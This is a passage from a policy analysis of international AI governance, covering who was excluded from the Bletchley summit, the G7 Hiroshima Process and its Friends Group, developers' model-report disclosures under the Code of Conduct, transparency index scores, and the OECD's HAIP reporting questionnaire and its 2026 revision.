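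The signatories argued that Britain had marginalised "the communities and workers most affected by AI", and that the summit therefore dwelt on remote risks from frontier systems. They cited people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm, loan applicants whom lenders profile by identity or postcode, people under biometric surveillance or discredited forms of predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed by large technology companies. They wrote that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

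The official guest list partly supports them. The UK Government listed 46 bodies under academia and civil society and 40 under industry. Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the list. But most of the 46 were universities, research institutes and think tanks, several of which worked specifically on catastrophic risk. The list included no trade union. The imbalance was larger on the second day. Axios described Kak as one of three civil society representatives at a session whose statement names ten companies.

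Some groups that attended made much the same demand as those left out. In a joint statement on the AI Now Institute's website, civil society participants called for regulation that served the public, citing software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometrics in schools and at borders. Inviting a few more groups would therefore not have satisfied the critics unless the agenda had also changed.

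Executives of medium-sized listed technology firms told Axios that they could not take part because Britain had reserved its invitations for the firms with the largest models. This was an overstatement, since the guests included small firms such as Conjecture, a London start-up, and Trail of Bits, a security company. Still, UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 18 larger, established firms among the 34 technology companies. Half of the 40 industry guests had their headquarters in the United States.

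The objections of states outside the G7 are harder to document, and no group of absent governments seems to have published anything like the open letter. Participants at Bletchley did raise the position of developing countries, which may lack the chips, data and other technology to build AI but will live with its effects. Exclusion could affect what these countries learn from safety tests. Under the testing statement, governments plan to share results with other countries where a model will be used, but only when they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A country outside the group would depend on the testers to decide what it should know.

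Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, defended the short guest list by saying that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that the goal was a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Ministers also pointed to earlier consultation, saying in a statement to the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders and that the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK had hosted discussions.

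The size of the building explains why there were few guests, but not why none of the 86 organisations was a union. Consultation is a better defence of the guest list, because an organiser can learn from hundreds of people without inviting them all. But the people consulted could not object to the wording at the summit, as delegates could, and the hundreds whom ministers cited were British, although the summit's subject was global.

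### How the G7 widened its reach

The G7 kept its membership unchanged but gathered a wider group of supporters for the Hiroshima Process. Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Friends Group at an OECD meeting in May 2024. Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off* put the initial membership at more than 49 countries and regions. *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries and one region as members by October 2025. By then, it reports, 26 organisations had also joined the Partners Community, a parallel group of companies, international bodies and civil society groups. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, by 春夏冬 (2026) on a Japanese news site, gives later totals of 69 countries and the EU in August 2026, and 52 partner organisations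 in October.

This expands participation beyond both 2023 forums. Egypt, Thailand and Viet Nam, for example, belong to the Friends Group but were not at Bletchley. The Partners Community also formally included civil society alongside the companies. CAIDP, an American policy group that trains AI policy specialists, describes itself in its publication *Hiroshima AI Process* as one of the first civil society members.

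Joining the Friends Group obliges a country to do very little. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) calls itself a "voluntary framework" of countries that support the spirit of the Process. Its Action Plan for 2026 is also entirely voluntary, and does not require members to pass laws or make their companies report on their conduct. Kishida said at the launch that members would work to implement the G7's principles and the Code, but the Code is addressed to developers, so a country without AI developers has little to implement.

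Instead, it mostly offers training and exchange, including workshops on the OECD's principles, seminars on governance, an AI academy in Japan run with the World Bank, and studies of how the Code fits with other frameworks. For a government with few AI specialists, this may be worth more than a vote on a declaration. The work is unevenly spread, though. When the group had 66 members, ministries and regulators from only four countries (Egypt, Japan, Singapore and Thailand) were among the project leaders. Companies and other organisations lead much of the rest. Some planned new events, such as a workshop by the European non-profit SaferAI on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI. Others, including Anthropic and Autodesk, mainly described existing work.

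The Friends Group widened the audience for the G7's texts, but its members did not help write them either, and the G7 kept control of the content. At a meeting in October 2026, Japan's communications minister, Fujii Hisayuki, presented the group as a way to share the G7's values globally. Only the G7 and the OECD discussed the security of frontier AI at that meeting.

### Overlapping forums and the United Nations

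By 2023 governments interested in AI already had many meetings to choose from. At Bletchley, participants mentioned work by the G20 and the African Union, China's initiative, and a South Korean proposal for a new digital order. Natorski attributes this growth to existing organisations adding AI to their agendas and states creating new groups for AI alone. He calls the result a paradox because frameworks multiplied while only a few states participated actively and continuously in the most important ones.

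When forums overlap, a deadlock in one need not stop work in the others. The burden of overlap falls mostly on countries with small diplomatic services, which cannot send experts to every meeting. Powerful countries can take a proposal to whichever group is most likely to accept it, or start a new group. An American and a Chinese initiative of 2026 fit this pattern. By June nearly three dozen countries had signed a US-backed declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In July China, Brazil, Indonesia and 26 other countries founded an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, according to Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026).

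Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, so it is the obvious place to give excluded governments a say, though membership does not by itself give them access to unreleased models. The Secretary-General appointed an expert advisory body on AI shortly before the Bletchley summit. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted both a resolution on AI for sustainable development and the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology. Natorski recounts that the advisory body's report that year found hundreds of guides and principles for AI but no comprehensive framework that represented the world's states. The UN's texts on AI are also mostly soft law, which states negotiate and then carry out as they see fit.

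## What developers were asked to disclose about their models

Most governments and users know little about a frontier model beyond what its developer chooses to publish. Both forums asked developers for more transparency, a term that covered three activities. The first is publishing a *model report* (also called a model card or system card), which describes one model's abilities, limits and test results. The second is publishing a company policy on managing risk across all the developer's models. The third is sharing information with governments or other developers, often because publishing it would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

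| Disclosure | Typical content | Main audience | The Code | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model report | One model's abilities, limits and test results | The public | Action 3 | Not mentioned |
| Company policy | Rules on governance, risk and privacy | The public | Action 5 | Closest match |
| Information sharing | Incidents, dangerous abilities, attempts to get round safeguards | Governments, other developers, researchers | Action 4 | Not mentioned |

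Under action 5 of the Code, developers should write, apply and disclose policies on governance and risk management, update them regularly and train their staff in them. They should also disclose, "where appropriate", privacy policies covering personal data, users' prompts and the system's output. The frontier safety policies that several companies published in 2023 are an example of such disclosure.

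In action 4 of the Code, the G7 said developers should share evaluation reports and information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, and attempts to get round safeguards with industry, governments, civil society and academia, while protecting intellectual property. Action 4 also calls on developers to report relevant information to the public, which blurs the boundary between this sharing and public reporting. It sets no timetable. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) found that none of the voluntary frameworks it reviewed, including the Code, required developers to share information on dangerous capabilities before deployment.

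The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK Government published, encourages everyone involved to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for measuring, monitoring and reducing harmful capabilities. Because this covers only plans, a company could satisfy it by publishing its testing plans but never its results, which makes the request closer to action 5 than to action 3. The Declaration does not define "context-appropriate". The term could mean that a small firm has to disclose less than a large one, or that a developer should keep the details of a weapons test from the public. The Declaration also lists "increased transparency by private actors" among the aims of the governments' own future policies, without specifying what developers should be transparent about.

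A company can do well on one kind of disclosure and badly on another. OpenAI had a detailed published policy when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, but it did not publish the model's system card until 8 August, as Pistillo and Stix point out. The policy set no deadline for such documents. OpenAI published the card for its next major model, o1-preview, on the day it released the model.

### The four items in action 3

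Under action 3, developers should publish reports with "meaningful information" on "all new significant releases". The reports should be clear enough for users and deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The G7 gave four examples of what to include:

1. details of evaluations for risks to safety, security, society and human rights;
2. what the system can do, and any significant limits that affect which uses suit it;
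3. an assessment of its effects on safety and society, such as bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
4. the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make the system misbehave) that the developer used to judge whether the system was ready to leave development.

This list closely follows a promise that American companies made at the White House in July 2023, which *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) quotes at length. The G7 added human rights and privacy but left out two limits. The companies had promised to describe tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly do so in public, and the July promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time. For the eight companies that joined in September, the comparison was with their own most advanced model. The G7 used looser phrases,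 such as "for example" and "as appropriate". The Code therefore covers more than the White House promise but gives developers less guidance on what to report.

The G7 did not explain what makes a release significant. The word could refer to a model's abilities, how much it differs from its predecessor, or how many people will use it. A release may be significant by one of these measures but not another. For example, a cheap version of an existing model may be no more capable than the original but reach far more people. Since the Code as a whole addresses developers of the "most advanced" systems, a company can argue that only its leading models count.

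Developers have no deadline for publishing the report, but they are expected to keep it up to date. The wording of the fourth item suggests that much of the material should exist by release day, because developers are supposed to use the red-teaming results to decide whether a model is ready. The report is also meant to help people use a system properly, so it is most useful when they start using it.

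Two accurate benchmark scores can still make a misleading comparison if the models were tested differently. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a standard benchmark for language models, on which Google compared its Gemini model directly with GPT-4. Google had given Gemini 32 worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step, whereas GPT-4 had received five examples and ordinary prompting. Under action 3, a developer could publish such scores without describing the testing method, since the G7 did not ask for it.

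The G7 Code of Conduct does not assign anyone to check developers' reports. Companies answering the OECD's later questionnaire describe their practices across the whole organisation, so an outsider who wants to verify a claim about one model still needs access to the model or enough detail to repeat the test.

There are good reasons for some of this vagueness. A list of required tests from 2023 would be badly out of date by now, and published details of a model's skill with pathogens could help people who want to cause harm. Developers also worry about costs, liability and competitors. To allow for these concerns without letting companies choose their own topics, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that every developer fill in the same form. A developer that withheld an answer would leave the field in place and, if possible, explain why, so readers could at least see what was missing. The G7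 could have asked for this without requiring developers to disclose anything more.

### Two models held against the list

GPT-4 was the state of the art when the G7 wrote the Code, so its documentation shows what a developer was already willing to publish. OpenAI released a technical report and a system card for it in March 2023, seven months before the Code. Bommasani and colleagues catalogued parts of both documents, and their entries can be matched to the four items.

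- **Evaluations.** OpenAI published tests for deliberate misuse, with the prompts, so that others could repeat them. It also measured how well some of its safeguards worked. Neither the White House promise nor OpenAI's documents had been written with the Code's "risks to human rights" in mind, and a reader would have to decide whether tests for hateful or biased output were enough.
- **Abilities and limits.** The technical report demonstrates question answering, text completion and other abilities. It also covers calibration, meaning how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.
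- **Effects on society.** The risks OpenAI described include hate speech, the amplification of bias and the generation of insecure computer code.
- **Red-teaming.** OpenAI described how experts in various fields had tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and gave examples of the risks. This is more than a statement that testing took place, though examples are not the same as full results.

GPT-4's documents can fairly be read as covering all four items at least in part, so the G7 was in effect asking for what one leading developer already did. OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size or training data, citing competition and safety, but this would not have counted against it because action 3 mentions neither model size nor training data.

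Grok 3, a 2025 model from xAI, is an example of how little a developer could publish. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that xAI shared no information about the data behind the model, its risks or the steps taken to reduce them. That leaves the first, third and fourth items empty. At most, such a developer can point to benchmark scores, which belong under the second. The image company Midjourney disclosed equally little about its model. Neither company submitted its own account to the researchers, who had to search for public information themselves and could have missed something.

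xAI can't formally be said to have failed to follow the Code, because the four items are examples, the G7 set no minimum, and compliance is voluntary. Still, a report without any information on risks hardly seems "meaningful" in the sense of action 3.

### Disputed releases

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until weeks later. Stanford HAI describes both the card and the technical report as significantly delayed, and notes that British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. About 60 parliamentarians signed an open letter of protest that August. Google had said in the spring that the March version was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It later told its critics that it was honouring its commitments.

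The dispute is over what counts as a release under the Code. Google's position has some merit, because a developer learns about a model's limits from early users and may have to revise an early report. But the public could already use the experimental version, and the Code expects developers to update their reports anyway. Google could have met both concerns by publishing a short first card in March and a longer one later. If a label such as "experimental" could postpone the report, any company could choose its own deadline.

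OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, and told critics that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. That would have been a strong answer under the White House promise, which covered only models beyond the industry's frontier. It is weaker under action 3, where the G7 wrote "all new significant releases" without a frontier test, so the argument was about whether GPT-4.1 was "significant". OpenAI could still rely on the Code's general limit to the "most advanced" systems. However, it had presented GPT-4.1 as better than GPT-4o, especially at coding, and GPT-4o did have a card. Customers who switched to GPT-4.1 needed to know whether it was also as safe.

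Neither company clearly broke the Code, and its wording gives critics little basis for alleging a breach. The Code lacks two modest rules: that the report is due when outsiders can first use the model, and that a developer who considers a release insignificant should say so and give reasons. OpenAI did give its reasons, but only after people had asked.

Action 3 does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Action 4 is not limited to releases, so developers should in principle share information about an internal model's dangerous capabilities. But they need to share it only "as appropriate", and the text does not specify when or with whom.

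Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, propose a more specific arrangement. Developers and others would break each dangerous capability down into the simpler abilities it requires. They would then sort these *precursory capabilities* into zones by how close each is to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would notify an AI safety institute as soon as its own tests revealed such an ability, whether or not it planned to release the model soon. The closer the ability was to the red line, the more tightly the institute would protect the information, up to classifying it. Institutes would also exchange findings across borders if the recipient could keep them secure.

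The proposal would give governments time to prepare, which a report on release day does not. But it relies on experts agreeing on which abilities lead to which dangers, and they may be wrong, since a model could reach a dangerous capability by a route nobody had listed. The public would also learn nothing from it. That may be acceptable for internal models, because the most sensitive findings are the least suitable for publication, but it leaves the public dependent on institutes whose own work is partly secret.

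### The Code among other policies in 2024

Bommasani and colleagues compared the Code with five other government policies as they stood on 1 February 2024. They used the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that an overlapping team had published the year before. Each indicator is a piece of information that a developer could disclose, such as how much computation it used in training or which uses it prohibits. Of the indicators, 32 concern the resources used to build a model, 33 concern the model itself, and 35 concern its distribution and use.

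One person read each policy and compared it with every indicator. A policy matched an indicator if it covered the same subject, addressed foundation model developers and explicitly required them to disclose or share information. The researchers left out doubtful matches.

| Policy | Building the model | The model | Distribution and use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as negotiated | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
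| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a US bill | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| The G7's Code | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's voluntary code | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The Code had twelve matches, the most of the three voluntary policies. They include all seven matches for the White House commitments, which is consistent with the two documents' similar wording. The other five are a description of safeguards, a notice to users that they are dealing with AI, a policy on users' data, and two kinds of documentation for people who build on the model.

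The Code's total of 12 does not mean that it was 12 per cent adequate, because the 100 indicators count equally, though they range from tests for deliberate misuse to the wages of data workers, and the G7 had no reason to aim for all of them. Only one person read each policy, so close calls got no second opinion. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that broad voluntary language is hard to match to narrow indicators. The exact ranking of the lower four policies therefore means little, but the large gap between them and the EU Act is probably real.

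The Code does not ask developers to disclose how they build a model, including the training data, labour, computation and energy they use. Action 11 mentions transparency about training data, but only as a measure that developers "could" take. The Code asks developers to describe a model's abilities and risks, but not to demonstrate them. Both the EU Act and the US bill asked developers to disclose the results of outside risk evaluations. The Code does not, although action 1 calls for independent testing. None of the six policies required developers to publish enough for outsiders to repeat their tests.

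### What companies disclosed by 2025 and 2026

The index also scores the companies out of 100. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). The 2025 edition covers 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition so far, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

The fall of 18 points overstates the change in companies' behaviour. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, adding questions on topics such as data acquisition and monitoring after release. They also added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, a Brazilian report from October 2026, also advises caution about the comparison.

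A third complication is that not all companies supplied their own information. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from a new requirement that companies submit their own reports. On average, each company's report disclosed information on nearly 17 indicators for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that only seven of the 13 companies submitted a report in 2025. Mistral did not, which may explain part of its drop from 55 to 18.

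But some of the decline is real. Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in 2025, and their scores still fell by 29 and 14 points. Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped answering questions they had answered before. AI21 Labs, an otherwise high scorer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

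Companies scored lowest for disclosure about training data, training computation, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They were already fairly open about evaluations of abilities and risks, which are the main subject of the Code's action 3. The G7 had asked for very little in the areas where companies were most secretive, so a developer could follow action 3 faithfully and still leave most of the largest gaps unfilled.

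Even the evaluations were of limited use to outsiders. Companies often said little about their methods, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. This matters for the second item in action 3, because a model that has seen the test questions in training will score higher than its ability warrants.

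Developers can publish a model's weights and still disclose little else about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can run their own tests on such models, which is an advantage over closed ones, but they cannot work out from the weights what the developer tested or why it considered the model ready.

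Reports from 2026 had similar findings, though they measured different things. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 repeated the fall from 58 to 40 and noted that developers now offer many leading models only through interfaces that they control, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Developers rarely share the training code, so outsiders can reproduce little. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. The institute praised Anthropic for publishing the instructions it gives its models and its specifications for how they should behave. It found that companies had published fuller safety policies, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. No company received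 more than a C+, as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported.

Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five had mediocre scores and ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest this is because large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. IBM's 95 points show that far more disclosure is possible. IBM and the two companies ranked just below it sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. IBM also has less to lose by revealing how it trains its models, since they are not among the most capable.

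Social media companies have been through something similar. Bommasani and colleagues recount that Google began publishing figures on government requests in 2010. Many others followed after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, and 88 technology companies had issued transparency reports by 2021. New voluntary reporting then declined steeply, and X, formerly Twitter, stopped updating its transparency site. When European law made reports compulsory and specified some of the figures, X had to disclose how many of its content moderators worked in each language. It had more than 2,000 for English and no more than two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. Regulators obtained those numbers because they had specified the figure they wanted. The G7 did not do this in action 3, but some newer AI laws do.

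## How companies report on the Hiroshima code

In October 2023, the G7 promised tools to monitor whether developers applied the Code as a whole. These became the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire that the OECD launched in February 2025. A company that completes it produces an *organisation report*, a public account of how it handles risk across all its AI work, whereas a model report covers only one model.

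### From a promise to a questionnaire

G7 ministers returned to the subject under Italy's presidency, in the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024. Their working group then called on the OECD to develop "appropriate mechanisms to monitor the voluntary application" of the Code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Because application is voluntary, the OECD cannot inspect companies or demand documents. It monitors the Code by asking companies questions and publishing the answers of those that choose to reply.

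Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, says in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) that leading AI developers advised the OECD on the framework's design. In the summer of 2024, 20 organisations in ten countries tested a draft. The companies' involvement helped because they knew which questions they could answer in public, but it also gave them a say in how much they would be asked to disclose.

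Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the questionnaire filed a report in the first round, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

The OECD launched the finished version of the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, in connection with the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series of summits that began at Bletchley.

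### What the OECD asked

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD matched each section to actions in the Code, and together the sections cover all eleven actions.

| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code | Example of a question's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 | How the organisation defines and classifies risks |
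| Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Which test results its public documents include |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | Whether it reports incidents publicly |
| Content authentication | 2 | 7, 10 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
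| Research and investment in safety | 4 | 1, 7, 8 | How its research reduces social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | 9 | Whether it supports the UN's development goals |

Almost all the questions are open-ended, with no limit on length. The third section shows how an organisation report differs from a model report. There the OECD asks only whether a company's public documents include the four items from action 3, such as red-teaming results, and doesn't ask the company to reproduce them in the report.

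A company files its report through an online form. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that this takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can gather the information, and offers a blank copy that colleagues can share beforehand. That estimate is realistic only for a company that has already written down most of its policies. The *HAIP Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) likewise provides a worksheet that organisations can complete from existing materials.

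Each company confirms that its answers are truthful to the best of its knowledge, and must leave out confidential material. The OECD then publishes the full report on its website under the company's name and invites the company to update it every year.

Nobody checks the companies' answers. The OECD warns on its register of reports that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. It also says that recognition under its "HAIP Brand" is not an endorsement of a company's practices or a certification that the company complies with the Code.

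### The first round

Nineteen organisations filed reports between February and April 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names them, and they include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as Japanese telecommunications companies, a German advisory firm and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. TELUS Digital, a Canadian service provider, followed in May. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys filed between October and December, which brought the total to 25.

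Nine of the 25 were Japanese and seven American. France, Italy and Britain had none.

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. The other five did not exist yet, although some of the OECD's later web pages imply that the analysis covered all 25. The paper compares answers across the seven sections of the questionnaire and describes the practices reported. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help staff understand how a model behaves.

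*A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) also notes that the answers varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure, and that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. This influence makes it harder to credit the Code with a company's good practice, because the company may have been preparing for a binding law.

The OECD opened its announcement by claiming that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The method cannot support that claim, because the analysts had only self-reports from 20 volunteer organisations and no independent evidence about any of them. They could show which practices companies say they have, and perhaps which ones are becoming normal to claim.

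Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 of the year's reports (all but the last), were more critical. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the rest combined the two or took another approach. Companies had told the OECD that they were unsure which of these approaches it wanted.

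As a result, a reader who compares two reports may be comparing a bank-style risk policy with the testing of one chatbot. Bogen and colleagues also found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. Many described red-teaming but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well it worked. This was partly because of how the questions were worded. For example, a company asked whether it has a privacy policy can truthfully answer yes without giving details.

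About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to other documents. Large companies did this most because they had more published material, and some gave links instead of answers. As a result, some of the least detailed reports came from the companies that had the most to report and faced the most public scrutiny. Smaller organisations tended to answer in the form itself.

### Two answers to one question

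The first question in the 2025 questionnaire was how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". OpenAI and Anthropic filed their answers on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI replied with about a page of text. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety policy that scores models by their capabilities. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model scored "High" or further develops one scored "Critical". OpenAI also rates risks by likelihood and impact, and classes them as acceptable, requiring mitigation or unacceptable. The company lists eight areas it pays attention to, including help with cyber or biological attacks, weak human oversight, privacy and bias.

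Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers one question with a single sentence, which directs readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub, a group of pages on its website. Anthropic answered most of the other questions the same way.

OpenAI's answer is more useful to someone who reads only the report. It explains who must do what at each level of risk, but not what a model must be able to do to count as "High", and it gives no example of a risk the company had judged unacceptable. Readers have to look for those details in the Preparedness Framework.

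Anthropic's single set of pages is easier to keep accurate than separate answers to every government and international body, and it can hold more detail. But the pages change. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* section later described a compliance framework for California's SB 53, which the state did not enact until September 2025. Readers who follow the reference from April now find a newer text, and can no longer tell from the report what Anthropic's answer was on the day it filed.

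The answers to the question on testing differed in a similar way. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had examined GPT-4o before its launch. It named the organisations that had tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. A journalist could ask any of them to confirm this. Anthropic again referred readers to its hub.

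The two companies' answers can be compared exactly on one question. When the OECD asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks, both answered "yes" without giving any detail.

Both companies filed again in 2026 under a revised questionnaire, so these answers show how the first version worked but may not match their current reports.

### Why companies took part

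No law rewards a company for filing, and large developers already have their own websites. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies but including four American ones. According to Bogen and colleagues' summary, motives for filing varied considerably between companies. The interviewees worried about how to combine flexibility with a standard format, and objected to the researchers' proposal to score or rank the reports.

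Bogen and colleagues, who conducted their own interviews and a survey with 110 responses, describe benefits both inside and outside the company. Completing the form leads staff to gather scattered policies, agree on who is responsible for what, and notice where a policy is missing. A published report may reassure business customers or attract recruits, and taking part gives a company some influence over later rules. Some small firms treated the report partly as advertising. Data Privacy and AI, the German advisory firm, used its answers to set out the advice it gives clients.

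These explanations are plausible, but they come largely from people with an interest in the project's success. Researchers were the largest group among survey respondents who gave an affiliation, and about half of all respondents knew of the questionnaire but did not know it in detail. Neither study measures whether filing led a company to change anything.

The reasons for not reporting are easier to believe because they do not flatter anyone. Bogen and colleagues heard that the time needed to decide what to include could deter companies, and they add that small firms may lack the necessary staff and policy knowledge. Firms that build on another company's model often could not answer questions about training data, and some specialised firms assumed that the reporting was only for developers of foundation models. Reporting also brings little commercial benefit to a careful company if outsiders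 cannot distinguish its report from a careless competitor's, and companies with weak practices have a strong incentive to oppose a format that would expose them.

### Version 2.0

The OECD revised the questionnaire after a second pilot, which involved organisations from seven countries, and launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It did so in Paris at an event of the Tech7, an industry group, held alongside a meeting of digital ministers from the G7, which France chaired that year. IT Brief Australia reports that Microsoft worked in the OECD-led task force that developed the new version, so companies again helped shape the questions they would answer.

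According to the OECD (2026), the main aim of revising the reporting framework was to make reporting simpler, especially for small and medium-sized firms. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections. It has 31 numbered questions, many of them in several parts, and most begin with checkboxes.

Each organisation first chooses one or more roles. A *model developer* designs, builds and trains models. An *application developer* puts models into products or services, and a *deployer* uses such products in practice. The OECD recommends which roles should answer each question. For example, the question about the sources of training data is mainly for model developers, whereas all three groups should explain how they monitor a system in use. This partly solves the problem of companies that did not know which role to write from.

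With the tick-boxes, anyone can now count how many companies use independent red-teamers, or how many involve a state AI safety institute. But the same ticked box can conceal large differences between companies. Two developers may both tick that they have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, even though one would stop at a level of risk that the other accepts.

The OECD therefore follows this box with an open question, 1A, on how a company defines the thresholds at which severe risks may count as "unreasonable" unless it reduces them. It suggests, but does not require, that companies give examples of situations in which their own models could pose such a risk. Question 1A is probably the most demanding request in the new version, although a company without formal thresholds may describe its decision process instead.

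There were no questions about AI agents in 2025, but now there are several. Companies that build or deploy agents can indicate whether they limit the tools an agent may use, require human approval for sensitive actions, log what the agent does and monitor how several agents interact. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", which is useful because it lets a company admit a gap without explaining it at length. Another question, on secure testing, has boxes for isolating a test environment from outside networks and for restricting its internet access.

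The question on systemic risk has changed less. In 2025 the OECD asked companies how they work with others on risks, "in particular systemic risks". The new question refers to risks with "potentially cascading socio-economic impacts" and provides a table of partners, such as regulators and universities. A company can fill in the whole table without saying which cascading harms its products might cause.

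Other questions still let a company answer without publishing the underlying facts. Most answers are followed by a space for the tools and metrics a company uses, but the company can name a metric there without giving its score. The OECD also asks which channels a company uses to provide information about training data, and one of the choices is "protected information sharing". A company can tick that its documentation contains red-teaming results if this is true for "any of your AI products", so one thorough model report is enough, even if the company released other models without one.

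The copyright checkboxes suggest that the OECD took AI developers' advice. Under safeguards for lawful data use, a company can tick that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data, or that it prepares data in a "transformative" way. In American copyright disputes, both are arguments that a developer needs no permission, and an author whose books are in the training data would be unlikely to consider them safeguards.

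### Pledges and reports in 2026

When it launched version 2.0, the OECD published a list of organisations that had pledged to complete a report. The list has 55 names, or 56 counting a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would fall alphabetically. Reports that arrived by 1 September would count towards the next OECD analysis.

On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports. Of these, 21, counting Google's, came from organisations on the list. That left 35 of the 56 pledges unfulfilled, including those of Mistral AI, Amazon, SoftBank, Capgemini and Zalando. The other ten reports came from organisations that had not pledged, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT. Four more reports appeared in November, none from an organisation on the list. The 35 organisations are late for the analysis but have not strictly broken their pledges, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

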